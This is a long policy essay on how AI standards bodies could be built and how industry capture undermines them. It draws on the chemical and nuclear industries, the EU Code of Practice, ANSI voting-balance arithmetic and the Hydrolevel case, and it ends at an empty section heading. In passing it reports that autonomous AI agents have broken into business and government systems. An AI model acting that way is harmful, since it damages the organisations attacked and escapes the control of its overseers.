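# Standards bodies for AI: industry participation, outside input and competing standards

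## What standards are and who writes them for AI

A standard is a written, shared specification of how to do, measure or report something. Standards define the shape of a USB-C plug and the procedures many companies use to protect their information. A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains standards. Most industries have at least one, often working well before legislatures take an interest.

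Artificial intelligence already has several standards bodies, and three of the largest developers are planning another without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Such bodies are hard to set up well because the people who understand the technology best mostly work for the companies that a standard would constrain. A body will probably write poor standards if it excludes those companies, but if it lets them make the decisions, the standards may not require them to change anything. This second failure is usually called capture, which means that a rule-maker comes to serve the firms it exists to constrain.

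In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private standards are still the most promising way to govern AI. They compare standards with government regulation as it works in practice, because any arrangement would fall short of an ideal one. They accept that standards are not binding by themselves and that industry can capture the bodies that write them, but they think careful design can keep both problems manageable. Older industries have tried many such designs, and their experience can be used to test this claim.

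### Standards, norms, policies and certificates

Mueller and Yoo distinguish technical standards from management standards. A technical standard covers the technology itself, such as an interface, a file format or a reliability test. A management standard covers the organisation, including who is responsible for what, which records it keeps and how it reviews its risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is the first management system standard for AI. A firm could fully comply with such a standard and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor checks the firm's procedures and may never examine the model.

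A norm is looser than either. It is a practice that most firms in an industry follow and expect one another to follow, whether or not it is written down. For example, testing models before release is a norm if every large developer does it because the others do. They have a standard once they agree on a document that lists the tests and the pass marks. Mueller and Yoo also mention "de facto" standards like CUDA, the software platform for Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia built alone and the market adopted. CUDA is closer to a norm, since Nvidia did not agree on it with anyone else. Statements of principle, such as that AI should be fair and transparent, also fall short of standards because they give engineers very little guidance on what to build or test.

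A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators enforce it. A standard is binding only if a law, a contract or an association's membership rules require it. A company policy binds the company that wrote it for as long as the company keeps it. The company policies that matter most here are safety frameworks, in which frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time) publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model shows them. Like a standard, a safety framework can include thresholds and test procedures, but a single company writes it and can change it.

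A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product or organisation met a given standard at the time of the check.

### Four jobs

A standard needs someone to write it, someone to test products or companies against it, someone to certify those that pass, and someone to punish breaches with a fine, expulsion or the loss of a licence.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, divide the work more finely and assign responsibility for each part. Governments make the laws, standards organisations write the standards and test procedures, academics and industry build the testing tools, and developers and auditors handle certification. In their example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines what that involves, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool measures it, and a certificate records the outcome. The scheme has no separate layer for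 punishment and gives developers a share of the responsibility for certification, so it best describes how firms comply when they already want to.

A body can do one of the four jobs or all of them. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards and leaves certification to others. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority in the United States, writes rules for stockbroking firms, inspects the firms, licenses their staff and fines offenders, under the supervision of a federal agency. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own member firms. The developers planning the AI authority are reportedly still undecided about how many jobs to give it. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes a body that would set benchmarks and might also test models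 in-house.

A body that both writes a standard and tests against it quickly finds out where the standard is vague, and it needs only one budget. But it has little reason to look for faults in its own standard.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Industry buy-in can mean helping to write a standard, publicly adopting it or complying with it, and a firm may do one without the others. Firms can decline to adopt a voluntary standard, but buyers, insurers, courts and legislators can make refusal expensive.

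Procurement is the simplest case, because a large buyer can refuse any supplier that does not meet the standard. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluating AI during procurement. That would be a natural point at which the government could later require a standard. Contracts between private firms can have the same effect. A shop that takes payment cards has to meet the card industry's security standard because its contract requires it, even though most places have no statute requiring it.

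Insurers can make cover or a lower premium conditional on meeting a standard. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped pay for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing body, because electrical fires were costing them money.

Courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks how a careful firm would have behaved, and an industry standard is evidence of that, but not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tug owners did not supply them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution. Regulators can also treat standards as evidence. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, in a post written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, noted that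 the US Federal Trade Commission had repeatedly hinted that following "independent standards" might help a company show that it obeys the laws the commission enforces.

The most powerful route is incorporation by reference, in which a legislature or agency names a private standard in a rule and the standard becomes binding along with the rest of the rule. O'Keefe and his co-authors describe the usual American sequence, without claiming that it is the best way to regulate technology. Informal networks of specialists converge on a practice, a private body turns it into a standard, a regulation refers to the standard, and international bodies later try to harmonise it across countries. Industry employees hold many of the seats on private bodies, and copies of standards often cost hundreds of dollars, although those incorporated into US regulations are free to read.

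The European Union has a more formal version of the same thing. Its legislators pass general requirements, and the European Commission then asks the European standards organisations to work out the details in "harmonised standards". CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, draft the standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A high-risk AI system that meets the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may show compliance without following the standard, but then it has to make the whole case itself.

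The first standard to get through this process was EN 18286, on quality management. The Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to keep a documented quality management system without defining one in detail, as BSI, the British standards body, points out, so the Commission asked for a standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after a Commission decision. ("High-risk" here refers to uses such as hiring, education and border control. A frontier model does not fall into the category just by being powerful.)

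Late drafts from standards committees can also help delay a law. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that legislators wanted to allow time for the harmonised standards and other support measures.

### Three types of body

If a committee's text can become law or delay it, it matters a great deal who decides the content. Industry control means that the firms bound by a standard have the power to decide what it says. External input is influence from people who do not work for those firms. It ranges from a written comment, which the body may ignore, to a vote or a veto.

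In an industry club, the members and directors are the firms, which may consult outsiders but make the decisions. In a balanced committee, firms vote alongside other groups, such as consumers, academics and public authorities, and no group may exceed a set share. In an independent board, the deciding majority does not work for the firms its standards bind, even if those firms pay for the board. For example, members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting standards for American companies, give up their outside jobs when they join.

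Mueller and Yoo use a coarser division, between consortia of mostly corporate members and "multistakeholder" bodies that also include civil society and academia. The term "multistakeholder" can mislead, because a body can give outsiders many seats but too few votes to decide anything.

The committee is the most common form of AI standards body. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, produced ISO/IEC 42001. National standards bodies vote in the subcommittee, so it is only as balanced as their delegations. IEEE, the engineers' association, sends its drafts to ballot groups that mix different interests. Its IEEE 7001 standard sets testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.

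CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the European committee that drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But papers from the European Ombudsman describe a complainant who had questioned the Commission about the range of experts on the committee.

NIST is a government agency and fits none of the three types. Its AI Consortium prepares early texts called "zero drafts", which then go to private standards bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helps industry develop voluntary standards and tests frontier models for the government under voluntary agreements. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for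 Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic groups best known for its tests of computing speed, also publishes a safety benchmark for chatbots. It is the closest to an industry club apart from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum is fully an industry club because its member firms govern it. None of these six bodies leaves decisions to an independent board.

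AI standards overlap in subject. When several standards cover the same subject and none takes precedence, the result is proliferation. This allows forum shopping, in which a firm picks the body whose requirements suit it best.

### From one laboratory's test to a legal duty

A requirement to test a model for dangerous cyber capability before release might start in one laboratory's safety framework. The laboratory's staff alone choose the tests and the score that counts as dangerous, and its executives alone decide whether to release the model.

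Other laboratories then take up the practice. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let CAISI examine models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently handed over versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing by an outside body has in effect become a norm among these firms, but each still decides whether to take part, and the centre has no permanent legal standing.

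To turn the norm into a standard, someone has to decide which attacks the model must attempt, with what tools and how many tries, and what score is too high. In the Frontier Model Forum the member firms would decide this, while SC 42 or IEEE would put it to a ballot. Replying to the post by O'Keefe and his co-authors, someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards doubts that any such standard would influence the leading firms much, since standards mostly spread good practice from those firms to everyone else. That is a serious worry for cyber testing, because the leading firms have the dangerous models.

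In the US, by contrast, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to build a classified process for measuring cyber capability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. Developers may see assessments "as appropriate", but a classified benchmark is hardly a shared specification in the ordinary sense.

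The next step is the audit, in which someone applies the test to a particular model. The order gives the NSA director the final decision on this step too, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The paper acknowledges that adding an assessor would take time, which could be a constraint because the government gets access for at most 30 days before a developer releases the model to other trusted partners.

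Developers join the order's framework voluntarily, and the relevant section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but stresses how much institutional machinery it creates. Congress could later make that machinery compulsory.

In the EU, the AI Act already obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and endorsed by the Commission, sets out one way to do this and includes cyber attack among the risks to assess. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Providers that follow it keep a Safety and Security Framework, in which they must also describe who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring risk, as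 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The requirement started in the laboratory's own document, which is now also part of its legal compliance. The developer still writes the document, but the Commission now judges whether it is good enough.

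## Why standards need the firms' support, and when support changes conduct

A voluntary standard has no effect if firms ignore it, so most people who set up standards bodies try to win the industry's support early. That support takes three forms, which are easy to confuse because a firm that signs a document tends to get credit for all three.

### Writing, adopting and complying

A firm helps write a standard when its staff draft text, vote on it or comment on it. It adopts the standard when it publicly commits to it, by signing the document or by joining an association that requires it. It complies when its conduct matches the text. Only compliance reduces risk, and it is the hardest of the three for outsiders to see.

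Meta could comment on each draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI but refused to sign the final version. Almost none of the small shops that follow the card industry's security standard helped write it. In the 1990s, American chemical companies wrote and adopted an environmental code, but their pollution fell no faster than that of companies that had not adopted it.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, sorts firms by whether they join an industry programme and whether they make the effort it calls for. Leaders do both, free riders do neither, and laggards join without making the effort. Loners make the effort without joining, perhaps because they already run a different management programme or want to avoid being associated with dirtier companies. A list of signatories therefore includes laggards as well as leaders,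 and leaves out loners who may behave better than many of the companies on it.

### The argument for letting firms take an active part

The usual argument for giving firms a large role in writing standards is that they have the technical knowledge, are more willing to adopt a standard they helped to write, and will mostly comply once they have adopted it. If all three claims hold, a body that gives firms a large role will change their conduct more than one that gives them a small role.

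The claim about knowledge is largely right. Few people outside the largest AI developers have trained a frontier model or watched one fail in internal testing. O'Keefe and colleagues describe standardisation as taking safety practices that are loosely specified or vary between companies, and stating them precisely enough for newcomers to adopt. Someone who has never seen a practice would have trouble describing it that precisely.

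But knowing how to run a test is different from knowing what result is acceptable. A developer's engineers may know better than anyone how often a model helps a user plan a cyber attack, and still have no special insight into what rate is acceptable. Their knowledge is also less exclusive now that government testers at CAISI examine the models too. Firms' knowledge is a good reason to ask them for drafts, data and criticism, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them the deciding votes.

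Firms can also use their knowledge against each other. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky defended honest self-regulation against overly rigid antitrust enforcement, but warned that companies could use it to harm competitors they feared losing to, often without the public noticing. In AI, a large developer could propose tests that are sensible for its own models but that a smaller competitor could not afford to run.

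Firms may be more likely to adopt a standard they helped to write, because they know what it requires and have had a chance to remove the clauses they found unacceptable. But those clauses may have been the ones that mattered. Industry authorship also doesn't guarantee that many firms will sign up. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes a voluntary environmental code that the American textile manufacturers' association launched in 1992. About a third of the association's members took part, and they tended to be suppliers of companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. Pressure from customers probably explains their participation better than the industry's authorship does.

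Nash also found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written environmental codes. Most of the seven were in industries that the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry. Drug makers also produce chemicals, but they had no plans for a code because people thought better of them. Industries usually seem to write their own standards after they come under outside pressure. Under the same pressure, firms might have accepted a standard that someone else had written.

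The claim about compliance is the most important and the least certain. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox describe how a code could change conduct even if nobody punishes breaches. Executives whose companies lag behind may feel embarrassed in front of their peers, managers may come to share the code's values, and companies may learn cheaper ways to comply when they meet to discuss the code.

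Many economists expect poor performers to join an association for the good name if it cannot keep them out, a problem called adverse selection. They also expect some members to do less than they promised if the association cannot monitor them, a problem called moral hazard. A shared code could even make matters worse, because companies that adopt it look alike from outside, which makes it harder for campaigners and customers to pick out the bad ones.

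### Responsible Care and the chemical industry's pollution

The best-known test of these two views comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, created Responsible Care, a programme that it required every member to adopt.

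The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified procedures and left the results to each company. For example, the pollution prevention code required ongoing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it with a scheme to use less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. At first, according to Nash, only a consultant who added up the totals knew how any individual company was doing. The association's directors were chemical company executives, one of whom described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

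King and Lenox tested the programme against data the association did not control. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports from larger factories on their releases of listed toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

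The researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. To estimate what a facility of a given size would normally emit, they fitted the curve E* = α + β₁s + β₂s² for each branch of the industry and each year, where s is the facility's size and E* its expected emissions. They standardized the gap between actual and expected emissions to measure how clean or dirty each facility was for its type. A company's score was the average over its facilities, with larger ones counting for more.

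Companies with worse pollution scores, and those in dirtier branches of the industry, were more likely to belong to Responsible Care in 1990. Large companies, well-known ones and those that concentrated on chemicals were also more likely to join, probably because the industry's bad reputation hurt them more.

After 1990 the members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That check used limited data, because it could estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

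The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. They fell faster after 1990, but most of that acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care, while members kept cutting emissions at about their earlier pace. The programme may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, it mainly changed the conduct of firms that had made no commitment to it.

The study's statistical models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved. It measures only toxic emissions, but the codes also cover accidents, transport and workers' health. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others at the start and so have looked dirtier than they were. However, later evidence is even less favourable to the programme. An analysis of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, which corrects for companies choosing whether to join, found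 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside.

The association tightened the programme in stages. By Nash's account, in 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for putting all the practices in place, and began giving a board committee the names of companies that were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the association decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. From 1994 members could also ask for an outside check, but the checkers looked only at whether a company had, say, a documented plan for a transport accident, not whether it would work, which is the usual weakness of a management standard. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry was by then answering critics by pointing to a new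 management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

### Who joins a programme that expels nobody

In a 2003 study, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, more polluting firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, a form of adverse selection, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply, and the less successful ones had no such history.

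The researchers offer expulsion only as a likely explanation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other differences between the industries. But the explanation makes sense, because a poor performer gains much less from joining if the association might later expel it and draw attention to what the company hoped to hide.

Expulsion is also close to the strongest penalty that a trade association has. Fines that competitors impose on each other are likely to worry antitrust authorities, and a company that dislikes the pressure can leave. An association that depends on its members' dues has a reason not to push them that far. Lenox suggests that governments could help by treating participants better in permit reviews and procurement, but only if the programme has already shown that it can deal with laggards. Otherwise, governments would be rewarding companies just for signing up.

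King and Lenox conclude that penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier, or journalists and campaigners with access to good data. They need to be outsiders to judge fairly, and they need enough information to know which company to blame. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King similarly argues that programmes that work usually get their power to discipline members from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation. The more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

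### Peer inspection in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the main example of an industry club that seems to have changed its members' conduct. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and they fund and govern it. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The title refers to the companies' position after Three Mile Island, when another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country, including the well-run ones.

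INPO writes standards for running a plant and sends teams to check whether plants meet them. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work and are hard to fool because they do the same job at their own plants. INPO then rates the plant. It does not publish the ratings, but it has shown them to the industry's assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has had to face the people whose businesses it endangers. The ratings also affect what a company pays to the industry's mutual insurer.

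INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's directors with a harsh judgement of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

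The evidence for INPO is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care, because nearly every American nuclear plant belonged to INPO and there was no group of non-members to compare with. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after 1979, but the commission tightened its own supervision in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused.

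Frontier AI shares some of these conditions. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, fewer than ran nuclear plants. A disaster at one developer would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. Autonomous AI agents have already broken into the systems of businesses and governments, and BetaKit links these incidents to growing concern among political and industry leaders.

AI also lacks other conditions that the nuclear industry had. Most of the nuclear companies had regional monopolies and regulated prices, so they lost little by showing another company how they ran a control room. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but this was far less than having one company's staff regularly inspect another's laboratory. No mutual insurer charges developers according to their safety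 ratings. The United States has no agency that licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and developers can withdraw from CAISI's testing.

AI also lacks the public data that revealed the problem with Responsible Care. King and Lenox could do their study because the United States had detailed reporting rules and the chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in the country. They thought a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody publishes comparable yearly counts of each AI developer's dangerous failures. An AI programme could therefore attract poor performers and leave their conduct unchanged without anyone being able to prove it.

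### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a test of whether firms will adopt a standard they did not control. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, to draft the text. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment, including developers, other businesses, researchers, civil society groups and copyright holders. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline.

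The participants had no votes, so the chairs decided which comments to accept. The chairs gave developers one advantage by holding separate workshops with them, which some campaigners criticized as privileged access. The Commission and the member states then assessed whether the text was adequate. Developers therefore had considerable influence over the wording but could not block it.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow down AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, particularly the copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its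 head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act, whose duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, whereas Meta can expect more questions about how it complies with the Act. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright. The Act also allows the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

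For the first year the Commission had no power to fine these companies, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. By late 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only a few months, which is too short a time to tell whether signatories behave better than Meta.

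Most of the leading American and European developers adopted a text that outsiders had written, which suggests that firms will accept some standards without controlling the drafting. Their part in the process may have made the text easier to accept, but the law behind it probably mattered more, because a company that refused still had the same duties and had to do extra work to prove it had met them. Meta refused anyway, evidently judging that the extra work was worth it.

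### The Paris call

The "Paris call for AI safety and security" contains similar requests to companies, but no law backs them. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November 2026. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), so did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

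The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when things go wrong, BetaKit reports. The signatories also promised to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and to develop and follow common technical standards. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

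Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did the governments of the United States and China. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part in the discussions, but their countries are not among the six signatories. Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

Meta's absence is unsurprising, since it had refused the EU Code and opposes the joint standards authority that other developers are planning. Google's is more surprising because it had signed the whole Code the year before. Google may have had specific objections to the new text. But its two decisions are also consistent with its incentives, since refusing the Code would have meant extra legal work in Europe, while staying out of the call carried no penalty.

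The call probably changes little for most of the companies that did sign, and the list of signatories doesn't show which are leaders and which are laggards. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had already accepted detailed commitments under the EU Code. Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that other people have built, so promises about frontier models restrict them less.

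The commitment to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public directory is modest, but it may turn out to be the most useful. If developers submit comparable results, including the bad ones, outsiders could begin to check AI companies' promises as King and Lenox checked the chemical industry's.

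## Committees in which firms share the vote with outsiders

A balanced committee limits the firms' share of the votes so that the other members can block a draft that is too weak. This works only if those members attend, understand the subject and don't depend on the firms for income.

### ANSI's rules for balance

Many American committees follow the Essential Requirements of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits standards bodies and approves their work as American National Standards. ANSI (2025) issued the current edition in January 2025. That edition still applied a year later, when ANSI (2026) told accredited bodies to confirm by 9 March that they complied with it.

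Participation must be open to anyone with a direct and material interest in the subject. A standards body may not set undue financial barriers, restrict votes to members of a particular organisation, or demand technical qualifications without good reason. It must also announce new projects and, on request, tell interested parties who the voting members are, whom they represent and which interest category they belong to.

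A standards body has to consider at least three interest categories: producers, users, and a general-interest group for people who fit nowhere else. It can add others, such as insurers, labour, regulators or testing laboratories. Members, including consultants, normally belong to the category of their employer or of whoever sponsors them to take part. Members who receive outside funding must disclose it in case it changes their category. A body may not create categories just to get around the balance rules, for instance by splitting manufacturers into "large" and "small" to double their seats.

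No category, company or person may dominate the process. For safety standards, the usual test of balance is that no category has more than one-third of the seats. For other standards, no category should have a majority. ANSI calls these figures "historical criteria" and can approve a different formula, though people often treat them as fixed limits. A committee that falls short of them must look for members from the missing groups. Nobody has to test for dominance unless someone complains in writing.

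Individual bodies base their own rules on these criteria. AARST's *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026), which covers American standards on radon, includes the one-third limit but says that it "should" hold. It also keeps committees small so they can decide quickly, which leaves fewer seats to share. WDMA (2024), the American window and door manufacturers' association, applies the limit to a list of organisations it canvasses for votes on a draft.

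Under ANSI's rules, people without a vote can comment on a draft but can't force a change. The standards body must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If the objection stands, the voting members must see it and have a chance to change their votes. Ordinary consultations often involve no such duty, so a committee under ANSI's rules will find it harder to ignore a good argument.

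An objector can then appeal to the standards body, and after that to ANSI. Appeals normally concern procedure, so an objector can win by showing that the committee never properly considered a technical point, but not by showing that it got the point wrong. The objector also has to prove that the decision harmed them. Standards bodies may choose to hear appeals on substance.

### A vote on a committee of 30

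ANSI lets each body propose its own threshold for approval. In ANSI's example, more than half of the members must return a ballot, and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. Abstentions still count as returned ballots.

Suppose a committee has 30 members, all of whom vote, and a standard needs 20 votes to pass. Any 11 members can then block it. If it is a safety standard and producers hold one-third of the seats, they have 10 votes. They need 10 more to pass a standard they like, but only one more to block a standard they dislike, because the other 20 members have just enough votes to pass it.

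The 10 producers can also block the standard if one outsider abstains instead of voting with them. That leaves 29 votes, and the standard still needs 20, because two-thirds of 29 is a little over 19. Only 19 outsiders are left to vote for it.

For a standard that does not concern safety, the looser limit lets producers hold up to 15 of the 30 seats, one short of a majority. They would need five votes from other members to pass a standard, but they could block one on their own with four votes to spare.

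More generally, if a committee has n members and p of them are producers, the outsiders can reach two-thirds on their own only if n − p ≥ 2n/3, or p ≤ n/3. Producers can therefore hold at most one-third of the votes without having a veto. If a 30-member committee raised its threshold to three-quarters to be more careful, approval would take 23 votes and eight producers could block it.

Low turnout can even let producers pass a standard without allies. If only 16 members return ballots and one abstains, 10 producers can outvote five opponents with exactly two-thirds of the remaining votes. A company can pay its staff to attend every meeting, so absent members are more likely to come from the other groups.

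The power to block matters most where no standard exists yet, as with many dangers of frontier AI. A developer that wants no new requirements gets its way if the committee fails to agree, so it doesn't have to win support for a weak standard. It may also find allies easily. A software company that builds its products on the developer's model, for example, would probably count as a user even though its business depends on the developer.

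### The letter in the Hydrolevel case

Insiders can also misuse a standard without winning a vote. In the US Supreme Court case *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), one committee chairman did so by writing a letter.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel entered it in the 1960s with a device that included a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a McDonnell & Miller customer.

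John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.

As usual, ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, so he answered a question that he had helped to write. He wrote that a time delay left no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. In fact, a device with a delay could be safe if it was placed high enough above the minimum level. Hardin treated his answer as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. A staff member signed it without checking it and sent it out on ASME's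 stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel demanded a correction in 1972. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it stood by the intent of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the affair in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It did not discover that James had helped draft the original question. His role came out when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

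The Court ruled six to three against ASME. It held that a standards body is liable under antitrust law when its officials act with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders could reasonably believe they speak for the body. The body is liable even if it never approved the officials' actions and gained nothing from them. Justice Blackmun reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse, and that if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its volunteers were doing. The threat of liability was serious because a plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case receives three times its loss.

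Justice Powell, in dissent, thought ASME's liability too severe. ASME was a non-profit organisation that answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed it to damages that could cripple it. His concern is reasonable, but the abuse would have been easy to prevent. Limiting producers' seats would have done nothing, because the subcommittee never voted on the first letter. A rule requiring a second, unconnected member to check every answer might have been enough.

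### The packed meeting in the Allied Tube case

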